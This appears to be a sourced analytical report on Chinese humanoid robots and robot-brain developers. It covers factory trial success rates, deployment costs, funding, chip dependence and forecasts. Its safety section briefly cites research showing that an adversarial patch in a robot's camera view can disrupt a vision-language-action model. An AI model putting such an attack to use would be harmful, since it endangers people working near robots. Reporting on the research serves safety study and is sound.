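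In March, Xiaomi reported that its robots had worked autonomously for three hours with a success rate of 90.2 per cent. Two robots took part in the trial, according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test*. The plant finishes a car every 76 seconds, and the robots had the same time for each cycle. Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, said keeping up was the biggest challenge. Three hours is about 142 cycles per station, so at one attempt per cycle the robots would have failed about 14 times.

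TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) reports that the success rate was 98 per cent by July, one percentage point below that of human workers. Robots also reached a 90 per cent success rate at two new jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins. The panels are flexible, which makes them harder to grip and place than a nut.

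Raising the rate from 90.2 to 98 per cent removes about four in five failures, a large improvement for four months. However, Xiaomi gave no cycle time with the July figure, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*, so the robot may have been working faster or slower than in March. Christa points out in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* that it is also unclear how many cycles Xiaomi counted, what it treated as an error and whether people helped. The robots are still prototypes with no outside customers, according to eWeek's *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* (2026).

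The table compares the main factory figures.

| Robot and site | Task | Number of robots | Success rate | Speed | Source of performance figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit AI at CATL | Connecting test plugs | Tens, including those at JD.com | Over 99% | About the same as a skilled worker | CATL |
| Galbot S1 at CATL | Moving and sorting materials | Not given | Not given | Not given | None given |
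| Xiaomi's car plant | Fitting nuts | Two in the March trial | 98% (workers: 99%) | 76 seconds per cycle in March | Xiaomi |
| Xiaomi's car plant | Sorting panels, folding bins | Not given | 90% | Not given | Xiaomi |
| AgiBot at SAIC-GM | Handling battery cells | Not given | Not given | About two seconds per cell | AgiBot |

### What one failure in fifty costs

A robot that succeeds at 98 per cent of its attempts can still fail often at a job with many steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps in a row is *pⁿ*.

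| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

To finish a ten-step job 99 times in 100, a robot needs to succeed at about 99.9 per cent of its steps. It can reach that rate with less reliable attempts if it notices its mistakes and tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the robot can retry a failed step once, the step succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². When *p* is 98 per cent, each step succeeds 99.96 per cent of the time, and ten in a row succeed 99.6 per cent of the time. Retrying only works if the first failure did no damage and had no lasting cause, such as a nut of the wrong size.

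Xiaomi's robot repeats a single step all day. It makes one attempt every 76 seconds, or 379 in an eight-hour shift. At a 98 per cent success rate, it fails seven or eight times a shift, or about once an hour. A person then has to notice the problem, remove the misplaced nut, fit another by hand and restart the robot.

The share of a worker's time that this takes is:

*h* = (1 − *p*) · *t* / *c*

Here *t* is the time needed to deal with a failure and *c* is the cycle time. In the next table, *c* is Xiaomi's 76 seconds and *t* is three minutes, which is a guess.

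| Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures | Share of one worker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 38 | 13 minutes | 24% |
| 98% | 7.6 | 1 hour | 5% |
| 99% | 3.8 | 2 hours | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 21 hours | 0.2% |

In theory, one worker could look after about 20 stations at a 98 per cent success rate but only four at 90 per cent. The real number would be lower, because failures sometimes coincide and the worker has to walk between stations. A three-minute repair also lasts longer than two cycles, so it would hold up the line unless extra parts were waiting between stations or someone further down the line could finish the job.

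The costs are worse for a plant with only one or two robots. If a technician has to stand nearby for the whole shift, the plant pays a full wage on top of the price of the robot. A worker with a 1 per cent error rate doesn't usually need a technician nearby, because a person who drops a nut usually just picks up another. Unnoticed failures are even more expensive, since a loose part may not be found until an inspection, or until after the customer has the car.

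Price matters too. *Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites a brokerage's estimate that a humanoid has to cost about 160,000 yuan to be commercially viable. The estimate assumes that the robot has to pay for itself in two years by replacing a worker who costs 80,000 yuan a year. Industrial humanoids in China cost 300,000 to 500,000 yuan on average. UBTech's founder has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

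A 400,000-yuan robot that works one shift a day at half a person's speed saves 40,000 yuan a year, so it takes ten years to pay for itself. Running three shifts at that speed shortens this to three years and four months, and running three shifts at a person's full speed shortens it to 20 months. These figures leave out repairs, electricity and the people who deal with failures. CATL's claims of human speed and round-the-clock work would therefore matter a great deal if they held up for a year or more.

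### Popcorn, snacks and medicine

A shop can also simplify a robot's job. The stock has known shapes and a fixed place on the shelf, customers can stay on the other side of a counter, and a robot that drops a bag of crisps does little damage.

The clearest example is Atom, a humanoid from Dobot, a Shenzhen company that also makes robot arms. It sells popcorn in a Shenzhen cinema for 14 hours a day without human help and averages more than 1,000 cups a day, according to 每经网's *越疆2026年中报* (2026), a promotional article about the company's results. That is about one cup every 50 seconds. The article doesn't give a failure rate or explain who refills the machine.

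Zerith, a start-up from Hefei, opened three trial shops in Shanghai in March 2026 where its robots hand out snacks. Lucia reports that the best shop sold more than 20,000 yuan (about $3,000) of goods a week during the May Day holiday. That figure is sales rather than profit, and each robot costs 199,000 yuan. The holiday is one of the busiest times of the year and novelty probably attracted some of the customers, so an ordinary week a year later would be a better test.

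Galbot has put robots in pharmacies with the delivery company Meituan, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), which describes unstaffed shops as important places for collecting training data. Pharmacies suit robots in many ways because most medicines come in small, rigid boxes with printed labels. But handing over the wrong medicine is a serious error, so a pharmacy needs a separate check on the order.

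Homes are less orderly, and firms still send a person along with the robot. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) describes a Beijing cleaning service whose robot arranges shoes, folds clothes and changes rubbish bags alongside a human cleaner. One customer was amazed to watch it sort her shoes, but found it inefficient and too big for a small home.

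### Why a warehouse is harder than a demonstration

Warehouse robots have to handle whatever parcels arrive, unlike a trade show robot, which can lift the same 20 cardboard boxes all day. Liu Lige of JD Logistics said that reflective packaging, soft bags and tangled tape define the limits of what a robot can do, according to Gasgoo.

Shiny film, soft bags and loose tape cause different kinds of failure when a robot handles parcels. Shiny film reflects the lights and nearby objects, so the camera may measure the surface's position incorrectly. A soft bag changes shape when the robot squeezes it, and its contents slide to one end when the robot lifts it, which can twist the bag out of the gripper. Loose tape can stick to the gripper's fingers or join two parcels, so lifting one drags the other off the belt.

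Such parcels can cause most of a robot's failures even if they are rare. Suppose 95 per cent of parcels are ordinary and the robot handles 99 per cent of them correctly, while the other 5 per cent are awkward and it handles half of those. Its overall success rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 96.6 per cent, and nearly three-quarters of its failures come from the awkward parcels. A demonstration that left them out would show a 99 per cent success rate, and more practice with ordinary boxes would barely improve the robot's success rate in the warehouse.

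A faster robot with the same error rate needs help more often. Dobot says its two-armed robots at China Post feed 2,200 parcels an hour with 99.9 per cent accuracy, according to 每经网. At that accuracy they would make about two errors an hour. At 98 per cent they would make 44, and somebody would have to step in about every 82 seconds. The China Post machines are collaborative robot arms, not humanoids, so a warehouse that only needs parcels put on a belt may not need a humanoid.

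Liu also said that a packer with a year's experience is several times more efficient than one with an hour's. He expects robots to improve with warehouse experience too. But somebody has to pay for a robot's first year, when it is slow and needs the most help.

### How many customers want a working robot?

Unitree's sales are good evidence that demand for humanoids that do useful work is still small. Research and education customers supplied 73.6 per cent of its humanoid revenue, although the share was gradually falling, according to TrendForce's *China's Leading Robotics Firm Unitree Reportedly Files for IPO* (2026). A laboratory buys a robot to study or program it, so it doesn't need one that can already do a job.

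Unitree has worked with car plants since 2024, but its robots there do only simple assembly, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling to Enter* (2026). Unitree has not promoted these robots on a large scale because they are inefficient and need constant retraining, problems that its founder, Wang Xingxing, described at the World Robot Conference. His caution is more believable because he spoke the day after Unitree's shares began trading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, when he had reason to sound optimistic.

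Large repeat orders would be the best evidence of usefulness, because a first order may only pay for a trial. There are few public examples. Dobot says more than 60 per cent of its customers buy again, but that figure covers its established robot arm business. Its newer embodied AI business earned about 45 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and had won 231 customers in total. That is less than 200,000 yuan per customer, which suggests most had bought only a robot or two, or were still testing samples.

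Chan, citing Morgan Stanley, reports that many of the orders in 2025, worth more than 2 billion yuan in all, came from state-owned companies that wanted robots for power plants, data centres or entertainment. State firms may buy partly to support government policy, so their orders are weaker evidence that the robots save money.

UBTech provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, up from about 45 a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half Revenue* (2026). UBTech defines full-size humanoids as robots at least 160 centimetres tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. These sales brought in 590 million yuan, and the company's industrial customers include Airbus, BYD and Foxconn, according to 中华网's *优必选中期营收12.7亿，全尺寸人形机器人收入暴增1445%，蝉联全球第一* (2026), another promotional article. UBTech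 has raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S factory robots from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000, according to Counterpoint Research.

Customers paid an average of about 640,000 yuan for each of these UBTech robots, four times the price at which MERICS's source considers a humanoid viable. Either the buyers expect much bigger savings than that source does, or they are paying partly to learn how to use humanoids. The customer list doesn't show how many robots each buyer bought or whether the robots are still running.

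Other firms have sizeable orders too. After AgiBot's robots moved more than 800 boxes a shift during a livestream in July 2025, the manufacturer Fulin agreed to take nearly 100, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai-made robots become full-time factory workers* (2025). RobotEra, which supplies China Post and the courier SF Express, had orders worth more than 500 million yuan by the end of 2025 and planned to start delivering a batch of 1,000 robots the following spring, according to Gasgoo's *Xiaozhi Weekly News*, which lists the company under the name Star Era. SF's parent group led RobotEra's next funding round.

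Market figures for how many humanoids do useful work may differ mostly because they label uses differently. According to Counterpoint, factories and warehouses took less than 18 per cent of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent. If paid performances count as commercial use, Counterpoint's figures for performances, customer service, factories and warehouses also add up to about 70 per cent.

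The worldwide totals also differ, at 19,100 humanoids in the rival count and 22,000 in Counterpoint's. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000 for China alone. UBTech may account for much of this gap. It says it sold 16,123 humanoids of all sizes, while Counterpoint counts only about a thousand, so the highest total probably includes small robots that the other two leave out.

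Even on Counterpoint's narrower figures, factories and warehouses took about 3,900 humanoids in six months, around 70 per cent of the number shipped for all purposes in the same period of 2025. Industrial demand is therefore growing quickly from a very low base, but many of these robots are still in trials. MERICS describes most deployments as small and limited to a single step in the process, usually with the robot in a supporting role.

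### Safety around people

Conventional factory robots usually work behind fences or slow down when people are near. A humanoid that works among people has no fence, so its safety depends more on limits to its speed and force. Speed matters especially because a moving object's energy is ½*mv*², where *m* is mass and *v* is speed, so halving the speed of an arm cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter.

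Spirit AI's robots control how hard they push and brake automatically when they meet too much force, according to AsiaOne. If the brain mistakes a person's arm for a box, the robot should still stop pushing. But a force limit can't prevent every injury, because a robot can spill boiling water or touch somebody with a knife without pushing hard.

Wheeled robots are also easier to stop safely. If an emergency stop cuts the power to a two-legged robot, the robot may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

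Gao Yang told Reuters that robots going rogue is not yet a pressing concern because the models are still too immature. He is probably right about robots that pursue harmful aims of their own, since a model that struggles with a bottle cap cannot carry out a complicated plan. But immature models can still be dangerous because they make mistakes, and research on VLAs has found two problems that are more immediate.

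One problem is carelessness. *SafeVLA* (2025), from researchers at Peking University, tested models in simulated homes, where a robot could complete its task but bump into furniture or disturb other objects on the way. Ordinary training rewards the finished task and may ignore the damage. Penalising unsafe events during reinforcement learning made them much rarer without making the robot worse at its tasks.

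The other is deliberate interference. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) found that a small coloured patch in the camera's view could disrupt a robot's movements and make it fail its task. An attacker would need knowledge of the model to design an effective patch, but wouldn't need access to the robot's software to use it.

Chinese safety rules for humanoids are still developing. According to MERICS, China has a voluntary certification mark for robots, called CR, and its industry ministry has set up a committee to oversee humanoid standards. A robot with a learned brain is harder to certify than a conventional arm that repeats a fixed program. Retraining can change how the robot moves even though the hardware is the same, so earlier tests of its behaviour may no longer apply. Inspectors can test the force limits and emergency stop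 separately if the brain cannot override them.

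## Who pays for robot brains and what their makers depend on

Few firms sell enough working robots to pay for developing a brain, so investors cover most of the cost. Chinese embodied AI companies raised 93.5 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 322 deals in the first half of 2026, according to the data firm ITjuzi, cited in The Business Times. That was five times as much as a year earlier and far more than the 57 billion yuan that Huxiu's *2026年上半年具身智能融资935亿元，行业从技术验证转向规模化落地* (2026) reports for the whole of 2025.

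### How much of the money went to brains?

Brain developers received at least about 15 per cent of the money raised in the half-year, but the full share depends on how one classifies companies that build both brains and robots. The 20 firms that raised the most took in 55 billion yuan, according to Huxiu. Seven of them were brain developers, which received about 14.5 billion yuan, or 15.5 per cent of all the money raised, and nine were humanoid makers, which received about 31.5 billion. The figure for brain developers leaves out smaller brain firms and whatever the humanoid makers spend on their own models, but it includes firms that make operating systems and motion controllers.

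The same article has a second breakdown, in which VLAs attracted 42 per cent of the money, world models 27 per cent, data infrastructure 20 per cent and robot bodies less than 20 per cent. The last figure conflicts with the first breakdown, in which the nine humanoid makers alone took 34 per cent of the total. Huxiu's *2026年上半年具身智能融资460亿元 20家企业占七成资金* (2026), an earlier count that runs to mid-June, instead puts the share of makers of complete robots at 72.2 per cent. Spirit AI, which raised 4.5 billion yuan in three rounds within four months, could reasonably be counted as either a robot maker or a brain developer. These figures don't establish that more than half of the money went to brains, though the reports saying so may be right.

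By June at least eight firms had valuations of 20 billion yuan or more, according to JRJ's *具身智能成WAIC最火赛道* (2026). They include Unitree, AgiBot, Spirit AI, Galaxea, X Square and Linkerbot, which makes robot hands. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI's High-Stakes Investment Race Grows Costlier and Riskier* (2026) reports that some early-stage projects had valuations normally seen two or three funding rounds later.

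The market cooled in the autumn. TMTPost's *具身智能2026下半场* (2026) reports 33 deals in October, down from more than 50 a month in the first half. One investor said his firm used to value robot companies at 40 times their expected earnings at listing. It now uses about 25 times, then takes off another 30 per cent because private shares are hard to sell. The firm would therefore value a company with unchanged prospects about 56 per cent lower than before.

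Some start-ups had counted on their next funding round. Wujing Dongli said in June that it had orders worth nearly a billion yuan, but half a billion of that came from framework agreements that didn't commit customers to any quantity. It couldn't pay its staff in August and stopped work in October.

### Unitree's share sale

Unitree's prospectus allocates 2.022 billion yuan to robot models, 1.11 billion to robot bodies, 445 million to new products and 624 million to a factory, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing*. Models receive 48 per cent of the planned 4.202 billion yuan, though some reports wrongly put their share at more than half. The model budget is about 22 times what Unitree spent on all research and development in 2024.

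Unitree raised 6.099 billion yuan, 1.9 billion more than planned, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026). If the amount for models stays the same, they will get 33 per cent of the total, and if all of the extra money goes to them, they will get 64 per cent. The larger sum is for the same four projects, and how Unitree divides the extra money among them will show more about its priorities than the 48 per cent originally planned for models does.

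Unitree sold its shares at 150.8 yuan each, or 219 times earnings (Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree surges 629.44 pct on Shanghai market debut* (2026)). They opened at 1,100 yuan on 19 August and closed at 845 (Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026)). By late November they had fallen by as much as 63 per cent, TMTPost reports. If that fall is measured from the opening price, the low was about 407 yuan, still 2.7 times the offer price.

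The fall in Unitree's share price matters to other robot makers because investors use that price to value them. AgiBot had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan in the first half of the year, according to Gasgoo's *AGIBOT Reports Nearly RMB 2 Billion in H1 Revenue* (2026), while Unitree had 1.15 billion. But AgiBot paused its plans to list and instead sought private investment at a valuation of 50 billion yuan.

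### Will the profit come from the brain?

Dermot McGrath argues that robot makers will earn their margin from the brain because hardware prices are falling. When competitors can buy similar parts, each can undercut the others until little profit is left. A good brain is harder to imitate, and once a firm has trained it, another copy costs almost nothing. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 yuan in the third quarter of 2025, according to Huxiu.

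However, Unitree was making a lot of money from hardware at those lower prices. Its core businesses, which include four-legged robots, had a gross margin of 60.13 per cent in 2025, so about 40 yuan of every 100 in sales went on making the products. After research and other costs, and excluding one-off items, it earned 590 million yuan on revenue of 1.699 billion. Few brain developers had comparable results.

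McGrath's argument is about what happens next, though, and a high margin attracts competitors. If the present gross margin is *m*, the price falls by a share *d* and the cost of making each robot falls by a share *k*, the new margin is:

*m*′ = 1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *k*) / (1 − *d*)

The table starts from a margin of 60 per cent.

| Further fall in price | Margin if costs stay the same | Margin if costs fall by 30% |
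|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 65% |
| 40% | 33% | 53% |
| 60% | 0% | 30% |

Unitree could survive a long price war if its costs kept falling, and making its own joints helps it cut them. A maker that starts with a 30 per cent margin has less room to lower prices. After a 40 per cent price cut, it would keep an 18 per cent margin if its costs also fell by 30 per cent, but it would lose money on every robot if its costs stayed the same.

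Unitree shows signs of pressure on profits and prices. In the first quarter of 2026 its profit excluding one-off items fell by 52.55 per cent, although revenue rose by 68.49 per cent, Huxiu reports. Higher research spending could explain the drop, so the margin on each robot may not have shrunk. But the average price of its humanoids probably did fall again, because at the 2025 average of about 158,000 yuan, the roughly 5,900 it sold in the first half would have made up 81 per cent of its revenue, up from 52 per cent. Cheaper models probably account for part of the fall.

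It is less clear that the brain will be profitable. Spirit AI, Xiaomi and Robbyant have all published models that competitors can download. Nvidia also gives away its GR00T models, and has good reason to, since every robot that uses one is likely to need Nvidia's chips. General AI models are also getting better at controlling robots, as RoboColosseum showed. The investor in TMTPost's article said one upgrade to a general model could wipe out the advantage of a robot model that took three years to train. If so, robot brains could fall in price even faster than robot bodies.

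A more convincing version of McGrath's argument is that a good brain makes hardware cheaper to install. TMTPost's investor looked at a company whose robots had a gross margin of over 40 per cent when they left the factory, but less than 20 per cent after installation and maintenance. Huxiu likewise reports that engineers have to adjust the software, hardware and connections for every order, so costs grow as fast as sales.

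Suppose a robot sells for 400,000 yuan and costs 240,000 to make, and the maker spends another 80,000 getting it to work at the customer's site and keeping it running. A brain that needed half as much adjustment would halve that last expense, adding 40,000 yuan to the profit on each robot even if customers didn't pay separately for the brain.

### Who should build the brain?

AgiBot's Yao Maoqing thinks every robot maker needs its own large model. This makes sense for AgiBot, which built its 20,000th robot in September, because its sales help pay for the model and it can design the body, data collection and brain together. Dobot has also developed its own VLA, according to The Star's *China's humanoid robot makers pivot from 'body' to 'brain'* (2026).

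Small makers can't easily follow Yao's advice, because training a model costs about the same however many robots use it. Unitree's 2.022 billion yuan for models would come to 368,000 yuan for each of the 5,500 humanoids it sold in 2025, more than twice the average price, but only about 20,000 yuan each if spread over 100,000 robots. A company that sells a few hundred robots a year needs either very patient investors or a model built by another company.

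Spirit AI and X Square started with the brain and build robots to go with it. X Square says it designs its own models, its Quantum robots and the equipment for recording demonstrations. It has also formed a joint venture with Holike, a home furnishing company with nearly 100,000 renovation customers a year, according to Gasgoo's *Who Was First?* (2026). This gives X Square a way into homes that a pure software supplier wouldn't have. But a company that builds both brains and robots has to fund two difficult businesses before either makes much money. AI² Robotics, which also builds both, raised nearly 5 billion yuan in a single round in June.

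Robbyant, a subsidiary of the financial technology company Ant Group, supplies one brain to many robot makers and also sells complete systems to businesses. Wu (2026) reports in *What if robots could share the same brain?* that Robbyant collected 90,000 hours of data from real robots, kept 50,000, and covered 17 major robot brands. The humanoid maker Leju then trained Robbyant's LingBot-VLA 2.0 further on data from its own Kuavo robots and launched the result in August as KUAVO-VLA-1.0.

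Leju got a robot brain from Robbyant without paying for the broad training, and Robbyant can spread that cost over many partners. But Leju did the final training itself and deals with its own customers, so it may learn more than Robbyant about what goes wrong when the robots are working. Robbyant has also published the code for the final training, which makes the model easier to adopt but also harder to charge for.

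The robot models LingBot-VLA, Spirit v1.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 all started from versions of Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, developers could keep using the old ones, but they would have to find another starting point or pay for much more training themselves.

Internet companies are also investors. Alibaba, Meituan, ByteDance and Xiaomi have each led a funding round for X Square. Huxiu reports that Baidu wants hardware to go with its large models, while the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi are preparing for robots in transport and delivery. These investors can offer a start-up computing power and places to test its robots as well as money, but they could also become its competitors.

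Robot-brain makers have drawn people and technology from the driverless-car industry. TARS, whose founders previously worked on self-driving at Huawei and Baidu, raised $455 million in one round. Like a robot, a self-driving car has to turn camera images into movement within a fraction of a second, and its engineers know how to find useful failures in huge amounts of recorded data. But self-driving cars are mostly designed to avoid touching things, so this experience helps less with grasping.

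Some in the industry predict that only three to five model makers will survive. The number is a guess, but it's plausible that few will, because training costs are high and they have to compete with free models. TMTPost reports that firms valued at 6 to 7 billion yuan are in the most danger, because new investors want a lower price and existing shareholders won't accept one. Many more robot companies than model makers could survive, since a small firm can adapt a published model to one job.

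### Nvidia's chips and the American export rule

Chinese firms now source much of the robot's body in China, but MERICS finds that they still depend on Nvidia's AI chips and software to train the brain and run it on the robot.

The computer inside a robot has to produce each action chunk in roughly a tenth of a second while running on battery power. Nvidia sells small computers for this, called Jetson modules. D-Robotics, which came out of the car-chip maker Horizon Robotics, is one of the Chinese companies selling alternatives, but switching takes work. GigaAI's model, for example, is fast partly because it uses software written specially for an Nvidia card, and GigaAI's engineers would have to redo much of that work for another company's chip. Many firms also train their motion controllers in Nvidia's simulator, so replacing the chip in the robot removes only part of their dependence on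 Nvidia.

Training uses much more powerful chips in data centres. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese firms can still use chips they already have in China.

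How much this hurts depends on the size of the model and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in training, *C*, as:

*C* = 6 · *N* · *D*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. The table assumes 1,000 tokens for each second of recording, one pass through the data, and 100 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can do.

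| Hours of data | Parameters | Calculations | Time on 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 3 days |
| 1 million | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 2 months |
| 100 million | 10 billion | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 17 years |

Actual training takes longer, because developers go through the data more than once and run many experiments. The estimates also depend heavily on how many images the model uses from each second of video. Still, a firm with a few hundred chips could train a model like Xiaomi's without renting more abroad. The rule would become a serious obstacle if Yao is right that robots need 100 million hours of data.

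Zhang Jianzhong, who runs the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads, also considers lack of data a bigger problem than computing, according to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026). His view is more believable because he would gain from saying the opposite. Investors are still funding domestic chip makers. Sunrise, an AI chip company, was among the five firms that raised the most in Huxiu's count to mid-June.

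### State money and official warnings

The Chinese government wants this industry to grow. Embodied AI is part of the national Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, and local governments have begun to fund sites for training and testing robots, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). AgiBot got such help as early as 2024, when Shanghai gave it rent-free premises where 200 people operated about 100 robots every day to record data, according to Gulf Today's *China's humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing* (2025). Free premises remove one of the larger costs for a company that relies on teleoperation.

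State funds also buy shares. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has invested in X Square, and several national and regional funds have backed AI² Robotics. Huxiu reports that large industrial companies and local state funds led or joined more than 40 per cent of the deals worth at least a billion yuan. Local funds typically want a company to set up in their area, and in return they help it find test sites and orders there.

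This can give a young company its first real customers. It can also keep a weak one going, because a city that has paid to attract a robot maker has reason to order its robots even if they don't save money. If several cities do the same, they may each pay for much the same product.

The central government has seen this danger. In November 2025 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, warned that the country already had more than 150 humanoid makers and that a flood of very similar products could squeeze out research. Investors don't seem to have been put off, since they spent more in the next half-year than in all of 2025. Official support also continued, and Huxiu reports that two government bodies aim to put about 10,000 robots to work in a hundred kinds of valuable job in 2026. This is compatible with the warning, which was about duplication,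 but a target for the number of robots gives officials little reason to reject mediocre ones.

### How American developers compare

American developers appear to lead in how quickly robots learn new tasks. Generalist, a US start-up, says its GEN-1.5 model completes about 60 per cent of simple tasks after watching a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, according to VnExpress' *Trung Quốc bước vào cuộc đua phát triển trí não robot* (2026). To succeed in 75 per cent of attempts, Xiaomi's newer model needed an average of nine hours of recordings for each new job, at least 2,700 times as much demonstration.

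The comparison isn't fair to Xiaomi, whose jobs included refilling a printer, while "simple tasks" could mean little more than moving an object from one place to another. A robot that fails four times in ten is also no use on a production line. But if Generalist's figure holds up on a wider range of tasks, a worker could show the robot a new product at the start of a shift, which would reduce the installation costs that take up so much of the margin.

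Results on public tests are closer. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 beat the Chinese models in RoboDojo's real-robot tests and, with practice, on RoboColosseum's arms. But Spirit v1.6 took first place from Nvidia on RoboArena. American firms seem to be ahead overall, but not by enough to win every test.

American developers have easier access to powerful chips, while Chinese ones can work closely with robot factories and industrial customers, VnExpress reports. Investors value the Chinese developers X Square, Galaxea and Spirit AI at about $3 billion each. Skild AI, an American company that makes one brain for many kinds of robot, announced a valuation of more than $14 billion in January 2026.

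Chinese and American developers still depend on each other's technology. Chinese robot brains run largely on Nvidia's chips, and American researchers test many of theirs on Unitree's robots. *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a similar reliance on Chinese manufacturing across the industry. A US developer can put its software on a Chinese robot for about $12,000, but a Chinese developer that loses access to Nvidia's best chips can't buy an equally good replacement.

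## When the firms expect general-purpose robots

Chinese robot executives' forecasts for general-purpose robots range from mid-2027 to 2036, in large part because they are forecasting different milestones. Gao Yang of Spirit AI forecasts a "GPT-3.0 milestone", while most of the others forecast a "ChatGPT moment", which is usually much harder to reach. The table converts phrases such as "within three years" into dates.

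| Speaker | Forecast made | Expected date | What the robot could do | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao Yang, Spirit AI | September 2026 | Mid-2027 | Make a reasonable attempt at a spoken request | Co-founder of a firm valued at 20 billion yuan |
| Han Fengtao, Spirit AI | August 2026 | By August 2029 | Reach a "ChatGPT moment" | Co-founder of the same firm |
| Han Fengtao, Spirit AI | November 2026 | November 2027 to November 2028 | Be of some basic use in homes, factories, logistics and shops | As above |
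| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | August 2026 | August 2028 to August 2036 | Complete about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar home | Founder of a firm that had listed the day before |
| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | October 2026 | Possibly October 2027 to October 2028 | Complete about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | As above |
| Wang He, Galbot | August 2026 | By 2028 | Do 70–80% of everyday tasks without special training | Founder of a firm that raised 2.5 billion yuan in March |

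Han's August forecast comes from AInauten's summary of his Bloomberg interview. His November forecast is in 金融界's *千寻智能韩峰涛谈具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”* (2026). The August forecasts by Wang Xingxing and Wang He are in The Jerusalem Post's *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots*, and Wang Xingxing's October forecast is in China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). Wang Xiaogang of ACE Robotics expects the breakthrough by the end of 2027. At a Shanghai forum that AgiBot co-hosted in July, several speakers said it would take two to five years, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青*.

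Gao also expects the first industrial uses of robots within one to two years and simple jobs in commercial services after two years. He said that entering homes is "far harder than both". Reuters' first report, *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*, put homes at least eight years away, but it did not quote Gao on the number. The longer version on AsiaOne the next day said only that homes would take "much longer", so the eight-year figure is best treated as a rough paraphrase.

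Han's forecast of some basic use in homes within one to two years could be consistent with his co-founder's, though the two seem to conflict. A robot that is useful for putting a few things away in a customer's living room could still be years from being something people buy.

### GPT-3 or ChatGPT?

GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI introduced in 2020. It had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Researchers were impressed that it could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. It also made up facts and often failed to do what the user wanted. At first, only approved developers could use it.

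ChatGPT came two and a half years later, in November 2022. OpenAI built it on a newer model, GPT-3.5, which it had trained further on people's example answers and ratings so that it would follow instructions. Anyone could use it free on a website, and much of its impact came from being easy to use. China Daily describes a "ChatGPT moment" as the point when a technology moves from concept to widespread adoption.

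The abilities Gao forecast are comparable to GPT-3's. He said people would be able to speak to a robot and it would take reasonable actions "to attempt the task". AsiaOne made this a much stronger claim in its opening sentence, which described robots that can "complete most general-purpose tasks".

Suppose someone asks a robot to put away the shopping in a kitchen it has never seen. It puts the milk in the fridge, breaks two eggs and leaves the rice on the counter because it can't find a suitable cupboard. The robot arguably meets Gao's threshold because its actions are reasonable, but a robot that usually performed like this would not meet Wang Xingxing's, because it would usually leave the task unfinished.

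Both men could therefore be right. If robots took as long as language models did to get from a GPT-3 milestone to a ChatGPT moment, reaching the first in mid-2027 would put the second at the end of 2029, well within Wang's August range. Unitree's other co-founder, Chen Li, said in July that robot models were about where language models had been one to three years before ChatGPT, according to *直击亚布力论坛|具身智能何时迎来“GPT时刻”？* (胡, 2026). GPT-3 appeared within that period, so by Chen's estimate robots may already have reached the GPT-3 stage.

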